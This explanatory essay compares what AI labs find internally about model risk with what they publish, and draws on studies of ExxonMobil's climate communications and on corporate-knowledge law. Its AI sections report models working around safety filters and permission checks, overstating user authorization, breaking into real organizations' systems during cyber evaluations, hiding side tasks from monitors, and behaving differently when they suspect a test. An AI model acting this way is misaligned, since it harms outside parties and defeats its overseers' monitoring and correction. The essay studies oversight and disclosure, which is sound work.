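# Measuring gaps between what AI labs know about risk and what they tell the public

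## What AI labs find out about risk and what they tell the public

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They test their models for dangers, record incidents in which a model did something it should not have done, and estimate how quickly the next models will improve. A lab's internal findings are the test results, incident records, forecasts and risk assessments it holds inside the company. A public claim is anything a lab tells outsiders about risk, from a technical report to an advertisement.

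A gap is a difference between a lab's internal findings about a risk and its public claims about that risk at the same time. A lab may play down a danger it knows of, or it may advertise a danger that its own tests do not support. Researchers have measured such a gap at the oil company ExxonMobil by comparing its internal climate documents with its public statements. They cannot see most of AI labs' internal documents. It is also unclear what should count as a gap, given that experts inside a company disagree and every summary leaves something out. How to measure a gap and which disclosure rules would narrow it are also open questions.

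### What the labs find out

The best-known internal findings come from dangerous-capability tests, which measure how much a model would help someone who means harm. Anthropic, for instance, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

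Testers also look for deceptive or unauthorized behavior that nobody asked for, such as lying under pressure, leaving the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which the model runs), hiding a side task from a monitor, or deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

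Incident logs come from use as well as from tests. Software scans what the models do inside the company and flags suspicious cases. This monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. The model sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorized. The logs include only monitored activity, however, and coverage changes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most remaining internal use of its frontier agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

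Internal deployment is a lab's own use of a model to write code, generate training data or run experiments for the next model. Much of this use happens before the public sees the model, and the public never sees some of these models at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a faulty or compromised model used this way could tamper with safety research or poison the training data of its successors. Reviews before internal deployment are therefore another source of findings about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment published in August, has a section on the company's own review process. The report also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon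 filters off*.

Internal forecasts and estimates are the least certain of these findings. One important estimate is how much AI already speeds up AI research, since a lab whose models help build their successors may have less time to catch problems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey on model use as part of its case that the risk from such automation was under control. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. A lab's public claim can therefore match its internal finding and still be wrong because the finding was weak.

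### From a test run to a published sentence

A series of incidents at Anthropic shows in unusual detail how findings get from test to publication, because the company later corrected its own account. In the tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and in a handful of runs a model got into the systems of real organizations.

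Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehavior this severe, and that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. The earliest of the runs took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not begin searching its logs until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 runs but did not include the January case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to speed up the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR.

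In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that surrounds a model). It based this on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, it had re-run the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw, and examined their internal activity. It concluded that the reasoning was biased toward the view that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong. It attributed the overstatement to wanting to disclose quickly.

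For about six weeks, the public description was milder than a full reading of the logs supported, and outsiders had little to check it against. Nothing in the sequence of events suggests an intent to mislead. Delay, incomplete searches and charitable interpretation can produce such a gap unintentionally.

Before publishing most findings, labs also condense a large set of results into a rating and decide what to redact. In September 2026 Anthropic restated its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low rather than very low". A reader who sees only those words cannot tell how much the evidence changed. In a risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave two grounds for removing text: publishing it might help people misuse a model, or might reveal commercially sensitive information without a public benefit to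 justify it. Both grounds are reasonable, but Anthropic applies them itself and has an interest in the outcome.

Findings can also reach the public late because labs normally wait until a model's launch to publish its system card, the document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, but they were not published until November 9. By then METR had already published a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and it had to refer readers to that assessment for its current understanding.

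### What the labs tell, and whom

System cards are the most detailed public claims, and their main readers are researchers, business customers and journalists. Safety frameworks have a similar audience, and they state which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. Vague wording is a more serious problem for anyone looking for a gap, because most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development, and a reader often cannot determine whether a company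 has kept such a promise. The study graded the documents rather than the companies' conduct, so a lab may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

Regulators receive reports that may never reach the public. California's law SB 53, for example, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that neither this law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what information about internal deployments a lab should disclose or make public.

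Investors read filings and offering documents, which companies write with their lawyers and which list risks to the business. These can differ from the risks to everyone else. Legislators hear testimony. The general public mostly learns about the labs from interviews and advertising, which may spend only a sentence or two on a subject that fills a chapter in the system card. Anyone comparing private and public statements therefore has to specify which public statements they mean.

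### How much a system card now contains

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and its more heavily safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026. Judging by the section list in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the system card covers biological weapons, hacking, cheating during training, sandbox escapes, honesty, tests by the UK government and the model's welfare. The card for the previous version was more than 200 pages long.

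The biology section, for example, describes expert teams working on set scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic described the model as a poor judge of what was new. Anthropic concluded from these figures that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

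Publishing this much lets outsiders challenge the lab's decisions. Mowshowitz agreed with the CB-2 decision but complained that nobody outside the lab knew what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He rejected the decision on a different threshold, for the automation of AI research, and cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to 3.

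A card can also disclose a number but leave out what readers need to use it. During simulated audits, Anthropic examined the model's internals for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. It found these signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with measuring this, then asks whether the model behaves better or worse when it takes the situation for a test, and by how much. The card offers little or no estimate. If the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, the reassuring results elsewhere in the card overstate how well it normally behaves, and readers have no way to correct for this.

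Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page published the same day as the card, opens with software migrations, two solved problems in black hole physics and a lower price. It covers safety and alignment in a section further down. Customers who read only the launch page could get a different impression from those who read the card, even if the two texts don't contradict each other.

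### Why outsiders depend on the labs' own account

Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself, and the outside testers relied largely on what the company gave them. METR (2026) based its assessment of the model mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member, along with background from METR's earlier work. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Such evaluations do not necessarily check the lab's official conclusions. In its summary on Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

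Even when evaluators have wider access, the lab can prevent them from publishing what they find. METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers still have to trust that the evidence supports those conclusions.

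A company can have the legal right to withhold information without using it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's own report, so they lacked any information it left out.

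Occasionally a finding reaches the public through an outside body. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 test runs. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October. The institute could report the finding because it had run the tests and held the logs. No outsider has that access to a model kept inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report for revealing alarming things the company did not have to disclose, but added a condition that any outside reader must apply: "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

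### Reasons to understate a risk and reasons to overstate it

Labs have commercial reasons to understate risk. Customers may avoid a product that its maker calls dangerous. A written warning can also be used as evidence in court, and labs already face lawsuits over alleged harms. Charnock and colleagues add that a lab may attract regulators' attention if it admits to running models with high autonomy and little human oversight, and that competitors could learn about its methods and plans from details of internal use. A lab that fears competitors has a motive to stay silent even when the risk is small, so silence alone is poor evidence that it is hiding something bad.

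Labs can also benefit from overstating risk because, in this industry, a model's danger is taken as a measure of its power. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June launch announcement, warned that without safeguards Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could be misused to cause serious damage. In the next paragraph it advertised Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". A lab known for building powerful systems finds it easier to recruit and to raise money. It can also expect legislators to listen when they write rules, and rules that are expensive to follow burden smaller rivals more.

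A motive to exaggerate doesn't make an alarming claim false. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) addresses the suspicion of hype about Mythos Preview by compiling the public evidence on what the model could do. This is the right approach, because a motive can suggest which claims to check, but only evidence can show whether they were too strong.

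## How researchers compared ExxonMobil's private and public statements on climate

In 2015, journalists at InsideClimate News published internal Exxon documents, some of them nearly forty years old, in which the company's scientists discussed global warming. Reporters at Columbia University's journalism school and the Los Angeles Times published their own findings at the same time. State attorneys general began to investigate whether the company had deceived investors or consumers. ExxonMobil replied that its accusers had picked out damaging sentences. It posted many of the documents on its website, pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists, and told the public to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind".

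*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 of the company's documents to test whether it had told newspaper readers something different from what its staff wrote for each other and for fellow scientists. The two researchers, from Harvard's history of science department, used content analysis, which means sorting texts into defined categories by written rules so that their messages can be counted. They did not ask whether the company had suppressed its research, and they concluded that it had contributed to climate science.

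### The 187 documents

The researchers sorted the documents into four groups by how easily the public could get them. The 32 internal documents were memos, briefings and reports, and all but two dated from before about autumn 1990, when climate scientists first agreed that warming was under way. There were 72 peer-reviewed publications, nearly all from ExxonMobil's own list, and 47 other publications, including speeches, pamphlets and conference papers. The remaining 36 were advertorials, paid advertisements written in the style of opinion pieces, which Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran in The New York Times between 1989 and 2004.

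The scientific papers and advertorials were both public, but they had very different audiences. The median peer-reviewed paper had 21 citations, and the researchers needed international interlibrary loans to get some of the academic documents. An advertorial cost about $31,000 in 2016 dollars and could reach millions of readers. Supran and Oreskes therefore treated accessibility as a scale and checked whether the message changed as the audience grew.

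### Turning text into categories

One of the two researchers read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each document, then read or skimmed the rest. If a document was longer than about 30 pages and had an executive summary, the researcher read the summary instead. The researcher marked every passage about whether global warming was real and human-caused, whether it was serious, and whether it was solvable. Earlier studies had found that people's beliefs on these points predict their support for climate policy.

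A passage on human causation counted as acknowledgment if it named humans as the main cause of warming, referred to a scientific consensus that they were, or took this for granted. It counted as doubt if it presented either the warming or the human contribution as uncertain. The researchers then used the marked passages to classify each document as "acknowledge", "doubt", "acknowledge and doubt" if it contained both, or "no position".

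Taking something for granted is a weak form of acknowledgment, which matters here because most of the peer-reviewed papers dealt with research methods or ways of limiting warming. One from 1995 examined whether making the oceans more alkaline would help them store carbon dioxide. People who design a remedy presumably accept that there is a problem, but such a paper commits them to less than a plain statement would.

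The rules for seriousness worked similarly. But the researchers recorded only doubt about solvability, including claims that cutting emissions would cost more than it was worth. They conceded that solvability is not a purely technical question. An advertorial could count as doubt even if its claims about the cost of a treaty were sincere, or even right.

To check that the results did not depend on one person's reading, both researchers independently coded a random subset of 36 documents, about 19% of each group. They reported how often they agreed, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

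α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers look for at least 0.8 and accept values down to about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Correcting for chance matters when one category is much more common than the rest. On solvability, the two coders agreed 97% of the time, but so few passages expressed this kind of doubt that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, so alpha was 0.84. On a document's overall position on human causation, they agreed 89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.85. Alpha for seriousness was lower, at 0.77.

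### Excusing reasonable doubt

A doubt that was sensible in 1982 could be misleading in 1997, because the science had advanced. Supran and Oreskes therefore excused doubt about whether warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt about whether humans were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, first concluded in 1990 that warming was real and in 1995 that humans were causing it.

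The researchers labeled a document "reasonable doubt" if it contained only excused doubt. If it also contained acknowledgment, they counted only the acknowledgment. An internal Exxon briefing from 1982 shows why this was needed. In it, Exxon staff wrote that there was "currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but they also gave a best estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. They expected warming but did not think anyone could detect it yet, which was a respectable scientific position at the time.

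### What the comparison found

The table gives the main results with the filter applied. The columns on human causation and seriousness cover only documents that took a position, while the solvability column covers every document in the group.

| Group | Acknowledged warming as real and human-caused | Acknowledged it as serious | Doubted that it was solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 3 of 32 (9%) |
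| Peer-reviewed papers | 39 of 47 (83%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 72 (3%) |
| Other publications | 23 of 35 (66%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Advertorials | 3 of 26 (12%) | 3 of 21 (14%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |

Of the 26 advertorials with a position on human causation, 21 (81%) expressed doubt and two were mixed. In one from 1997, Mobil told readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

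The researchers used Fisher's exact test to judge whether differences like these could be due to chance. The test holds fixed the number of documents in each group and the number taking each position, then gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. It works on small samples because it counts the possible arrangements directly. A simplified version compares the internal documents with the advertorials by whether each document acknowledged human-caused warming. Of these 46 documents, 19 did, and 16 of the 19 were internal. If the 19 had fallen at random among the 46, a split this uneven would happen about three times in a million. Supran and Oreskes reported a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻¹³ for peer-reviewed papers against advertorials, using the full set of positions.

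Such small p-values make the evidence look more conclusive than it is. The test treats every document as independent, but one scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed papers, and nine of the advertorials expressing doubt appeared in 1997, the year of the Kyoto climate negotiations. The test rules out only chance as an explanation, so it cannot detect a biased selection of documents.

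The study's evidence is much weaker on whether the company understated how bad climate change would be than on whether it publicly doubted that the problem existed. The variation in positions on seriousness across the four groups had a p-value of 0.11, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper describes it as significant. Only ten peer-reviewed papers took any position on seriousness, and nearly half of the internal documents that took one were mixed.

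The advertorials' omissions gave a clearer result. If governments limit emissions, an oil company may be unable to sell some of its reserves, which investors call stranded assets. Supran and Oreskes found allusions to this possibility in 24 documents, seven of them internal, but in none of the advertorials. Five of the 24 also contained figures for how much carbon the world could still emit within a given limit, all within a factor of two of later estimates.

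### Without the filter

The filter widens the measured gap even though it excuses doubt, because most of that doubt is in the internal documents. Without the filter, the researchers counted 18 internal documents as taking a position. Of these, 11 (61%) were mixed, three (17%) plainly acknowledged human-caused warming, and four (22%) expressed only doubt. The share that plainly acknowledged warming was only slightly higher than the 12% among advertorials.

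Even without the filter, though, a large difference remains, with some acknowledgment in 14 of the 18 internal documents compared with five of the 26 advertorials. The unfiltered numbers support the narrower claim that Exxon's staff discussed both the evidence and the uncertainties while its advertisements presented mostly the uncertainties. They don't support the claim that Exxon privately accepted what it publicly denied. Supran and Oreskes made the narrower claim themselves, and it is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off dates.

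A further difficulty is that most of the internal documents date from before 1990 and all of the advertorials from 1989 or later, so the private and public statements were mostly not made at the same time. The evidence for warming grew stronger in between, which makes the later doubt harder to excuse if the company's staff kept up with the science, and there are signs that they did. An internal primer that Mobil co-wrote in 1995 for an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, rejected the arguments of climate contrarians. During the years when the advertorials ran, company scientists also published papers acknowledging human-caused warming. But those papers were public, so they show that the company told different audiences different things, not that its public claims differed from its private knowledge. A 2023 study of the company's own temperature forecasts gives more direct evidence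 of what it knew.

Supran and Oreskes used the difference in readership and particular misstatements, as well as the coding, to support their conclusion that ExxonMobil misled the public. In 2000, for instance, the company illustrated an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with a reconstruction of temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called this use of them "very misleading" because temperatures in one part of the Atlantic could not represent those of the whole planet.

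### The company's objections

ExxonMobil first responded that a few sentences in two advertorials undercut the analysis. Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, answered that the 187 documents analyzed already included both.

More substantial criticism came from Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University who specializes in content analysis. ExxonMobil paid her to review the study and filed her review in a Texas court in 2018. Two years later, the journal that published the study ran *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Swarup, 2020), a rebuttal by Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president of research and development.

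Both critics objected to how the documents were selected. Swarup said that the researchers had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials and that Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" them, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. The advertorials did come from a collection that Greenpeace had compiled. Neuendorf objected that the documents were neither a complete set nor a random sample, InsideSources reported. If so, the researchers' percentages describe only the documents they examined.

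They also objected that the study treated two companies as one. Exxon and Mobil were competitors until they merged in 1999. The internal documents were overwhelmingly Exxon's, but the Daily Caller News Foundation counted 25 of the 36 advertorials as dating from before the merger, and Mobil had placed those. This objection is serious because a company doesn't contradict itself when its memos disagree with another company's advertisements.

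Neuendorf also argued that coders should ideally not know what a study is trying to find, but here the investigators coded the documents themselves. She cited a 2015 tweet, quoted in Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, in which Oreskes answered the question of whether Exxon had deliberately misled the public: "Of course they did!" Neuendorf added that the rules let coders skim documents and draw on outside context, which varies from one reader to the next. Finally, she argued that content analysis cannot establish how a text affected its readers.

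ExxonMobil's payment to Neuendorf is a reason to check her arguments, but it does not show that they are wrong. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) emphasized that Swarup described her review as done at ExxonMobil's request without mentioning that the company had paid for it. Neuendorf herself stated at the start of her paper that ExxonMobil had retained and paid her, as the Washington Free Beacon noted in *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. Critics of the original study also objected to its funding from Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund.

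Supran and Oreskes replied that 4% or less of the two companies' advertorials in the Times took any position on global warming, so a relevant sample was bound to be small. They said they had attributed each advertorial to the company that placed it, and that the merged company had inherited responsibility for both predecessors. They also observed that Swarup had disputed none of their findings about the 187 documents. Inherited responsibility may settle who is liable today, but showing what Mobil knew when it bought the advertisements required more evidence.

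### The 2020 addendum

Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, searched a newspaper archive for any advertisement in the Times that named the companies and used one of 13 climate-related words. A second search covered the Thursdays on which Mobil usually ran its advertorials. Together with the original collection, this produced 1,448 advertisements from 1924 to 2013. Eight research assistants did most of the initial sorting for relevance. Supran and Oreskes then used the original rules to code the 267 relevant advertisements, 61 of which took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused.

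For 1989 to 2004, the period of the first study, the number of advertorials that took a position rose from 26 to 39. The share expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72%, and the share expressing acknowledgment rose from 12% to 21%. Only about half of the 13 new advertorials seem to have expressed doubt, although the researchers also revised some of their earlier codes. The original collection probably did overrepresent the most damaging advertisements, as Swarup suspected, but the bias was far too small to explain the result.

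From 1972 to 2009, 51% of advertorials with a position expressed doubt about human-caused warming and 38% acknowledged it. After 2004, a majority of 15 acknowledged it, but 14 of those 15 did so only implicitly, usually by discussing how to cut emissions.

The addendum also separated the companies. Between 2000 and 2004, after the merger, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position (75%) expressed doubt. Exxon's internal documents and the merged company's advertisements come from the same corporate line, and the difference between them was very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵). This answers the objection for the years after 1999. On seriousness, however, the same comparison gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.093), and comparing the advertisements with the other publications showed no detectable difference.

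The evidence on Mobil before the merger is thinner. Supran and Oreskes, in their reply to Swarup, cited a 1983 Mobil status report on the greenhouse effect. The report noted considerable scientific uncertainty, but described theories that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3 to 6 °F, and warned that concern about the problem might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. The addendum adds a budget proposal from the early 1990s to give $25,000 a year to a Columbia University laboratory studying the oceans' role in climate. One stated benefit was that Mobil's scientists would get to know leading experts. These documents make it hard to believe that Mobil was unaware of mainstream climate science when it advertised against it. But they are only a handful of examples, and nobody has coded a body of Mobil's internal documents as Supran and Oreskes did for Exxon's.

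### Which objections remain

The addendum largely answers the complaint about the choice of advertorials, at least for one newspaper. Supran and Oreskes acknowledged that their searches could have missed some advertorials and invited ExxonMobil to publish a complete archive.

The second study used the same 32 internal documents as the first, so it doesn't address how they were chosen. Outsiders don't know how many other documents exist or what is in them, and journalists may have favored striking memos. ExxonMobil offered 22 of the 32 in its defense and could have added others that put it in a better light, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely. But neither the company nor the journalists chose documents at random, so the 80% should not be taken as an estimate for everything in Exxon's files.

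The objection about the coders also stands. The research assistants only sorted advertisements for relevance, and the two authors again did the main coding themselves. A high alpha doesn't answer the objection, because it measures whether two people apply a rule in the same way, and two people with the same expectations may make the same mistakes. Prejudice could have changed the coding of borderline cases, but many of the advertorials are not borderline, and a neutral coder would have to reverse most of them to close a gap between 12% and 80%. The researchers also published the quotations behind every code, so anyone can check them. Their expectations could have mattered more in the design of the rules, since the decision to excuse early doubt moved the internal figure from 17% to 80%, far more than a few disputed passages could.

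Neuendorf was right that the study contains no data on what readers of the Times came to believe. Supran and Oreskes pointed to an experiment by other researchers in which a real ExxonMobil advertorial changed how important readers thought an issue was, but that does not show that these advertisements left people with false beliefs about climate. The coding can establish that the company's messages differed by audience, but whether that counts as misleading people if nobody was deceived depends on how "misled" is defined.

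### Differences of emphasis

Under the coding rules, an advertorial about managing "the risks of climate change" and a paper on how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause can both count as acknowledgment. To look for differences that these rules miss, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) compared the wording of 180 documents: the same 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers, plus 76 advertorials that took any position on climate.

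Their simplest measure, the frequency score, compares how often a word occurs in two sets of texts after adjusting for length. "Risk" or "risks" appeared 49 times in about 34,000 words of advertorials and seven times in about 70,000 words of internal documents, or roughly 14 times and once per 10,000 words. The score is the advertorials' share of those two rates combined, which is 93%. A score of 0% or 100% would mean that the word appeared in only one set.

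Rare words can reach extreme scores by accident, so the researchers also calculated a log-likelihood ratio, G², which gives more weight to words with many occurrences:

G² = 2 × Σ O ln(O ÷ E)

Here O is the number of times a word actually appears in each set, E is the number expected if it were equally common in both, and the sum runs over the two sets. If the 56 uses of "risk" had been divided in proportion to the length of the texts, about 18 would have been in the advertorials and 38 in the internal documents. The advertorials actually had 49 and the internal documents seven, which gives a G² of about 72. If the word were equally common in both sets, G² would exceed 11 only about one time in a thousand.

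By these measures, the advertorials made heavy use of the terms "demand", "needs", "consumers" and "energy efficiency". The internal documents contained many more references to fossil fuels as a source of carbon dioxide. A 1982 memo mentioned "the connection between Exxon's major business and the role of fossil fuel combustion" in raising carbon dioxide levels. A 1999 Mobil advertorial stated that "growing demand will boost CO2 emissions". Both statements are true and neither expresses doubt, but the advertorial attributes the problem to customers, whereas the memo attributes it to the company's product.

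Besides counting words, Supran and Oreskes used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and read the advertorials closely. They concluded that, starting in the mid-2000s, ExxonMobil moved from open doubt to describing climate change as a future risk, consumer demand as its cause, and fossil fuels as indispensable. They compared this with the tobacco industry's practice of conceding that smoking was a "risk factor" while denying that anyone had proved it caused disease. In ExxonMobil's 2005 corporate citizenship report, a member of the public asked why the company would not recognize that climate change was real. The company replied that it "recognizes the risk of climate change and its potential impact".

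Word counts require less judgment from the researcher than position codes, but they are easier to misread. An advertisement and a technical memo would differ in vocabulary even if a company were candid in both, which is why "figure" and "ppm" (parts per million) are among the words typical of the internal documents. "Risk" is also an ordinary term in science and regulation, as the authors acknowledged, so its frequency alone does not prove a strategy. Comparing advertorials with each other avoids most of the genre problem. Mobil's advertorials from before the merger used "risk" or "risks" three times in about 16,000 words, while ExxonMobil's used them 46 times in about 18,000.

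## What it means for a company to know about a risk

Coding a memo establishes what its author wrote. Saying that the company knew what was in the memo is a further claim, and it may mean any of five things. The weakest is that a result exists somewhere in the company's files. In January 2026, one of Anthropic's models got into a real organization's systems. The transcripts were in Anthropic's logs, but apparently nobody there read them until staff found them in August.

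When people say a company knew about a risk, they may also mean that a specialist on its staff had reached a conclusion about the risk, that managers with the power to act had heard that conclusion, or that the company had acted on it. Or they may mean only that the company should have known, because a careful company in its position would have looked for the risk.

Exxon's records contain evidence for several of these. In July 1977, company scientist James Black briefed Exxon's Management Committee on global warming, and in 1982 another briefing circulated widely among managers. *Written Testimony submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee On The Budget* (Supran, 2024) points out that a 1980 Exxon communications plan described climate research as significant to the company because future limits on carbon dioxide could restrict the burning of fossil fuels. The staff who wrote that plan were already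 treating the science as a business matter.

A company's actions are only indirect evidence of what it believes, though, because companies also prepare for events they think are unlikely. A lab that guards against a model copying itself to outside computers may still think this is unlikely to happen. Distribution lists and meeting minutes are better evidence of what managers heard, but they can't show whether the managers were convinced.

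### How courts attribute knowledge to a company

Under the American law of agency, courts generally treat a company as knowing what an employee knows if the knowledge concerns the employee's job. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. A safety researcher's discovery about a model would normally count as the company's knowledge even if the chief executive never heard of it. The main exception is for employees who act against the company, for instance by hiding their own fraud against it.

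Imputation requires at least one employee who knows the whole fact, but the doctrine of collective knowledge does not. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jurors to add up what the employees knew, so that if one employee understood one part of the reporting rule and a colleague understood another, the bank understood both. A federal appeals court approved the instruction because companies divide information among their staff and could otherwise escape responsibility by doing so.

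The main objection is that combining fragments of what employees know can create a guilty state of mind that no person had. The law punishes knowing misconduct more severely because the wrongdoer chose to go ahead despite knowing the facts, and employees who each know only a harmless fragment have made no such choice. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let employees' knowledge be combined in this way to prove that a contractor knowingly made false claims. In the 1987 case, there was also evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, so the case against it was stronger than the doctrine suggests.

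The objection applies well to AI labs. Suppose one team learns that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, while another team bases its risk estimate on how the model behaves in tests. The first team's finding undermines the second team's estimate. But if nobody has connected the two, the lab doesn't know that its estimate is unsound, even though it has the information to work this out. It has failed to share information internally, which may be negligent but is not concealment.

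Willful blindness means avoiding learning a fact in order to be able to deny knowing it later. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In that case, a manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge.

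Under this standard, a lab might be willfully blind if its managers strongly suspected that a model could help build a weapon and canceled a test for this to keep the result out of the lab's records. Skipping a test because it is expensive, or because nobody thought of it, does not meet the standard.

The "should have known" standard, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, doesn't require that a company suspected anything. It is the usual standard in negligence cases, but it can't establish a gap between internal findings and public claims. A lab that never looked for a risk can be accused of carelessness, but it has no finding to compare with what it told the public.

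### Testing Exxon's forecasts against later warming

A specialist's conclusion may have been a poor one even if managers heard it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how good the company's climate forecasts were. They searched the internal documents and peer-reviewed papers from the 2017 coding study for projections of future temperature that also gave the carbon dioxide levels behind them. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections themselves, nearly always with academic co-authors, and had taken the other four from outside research.

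The researchers digitized the graphs and fitted a straight line to each projection to get a rate of warming per decade. They did the same for the temperatures observed from the projection's publication to 2019, or to the projection's final year if that came sooner. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero, meaning that the known uncertainties could explain the difference.

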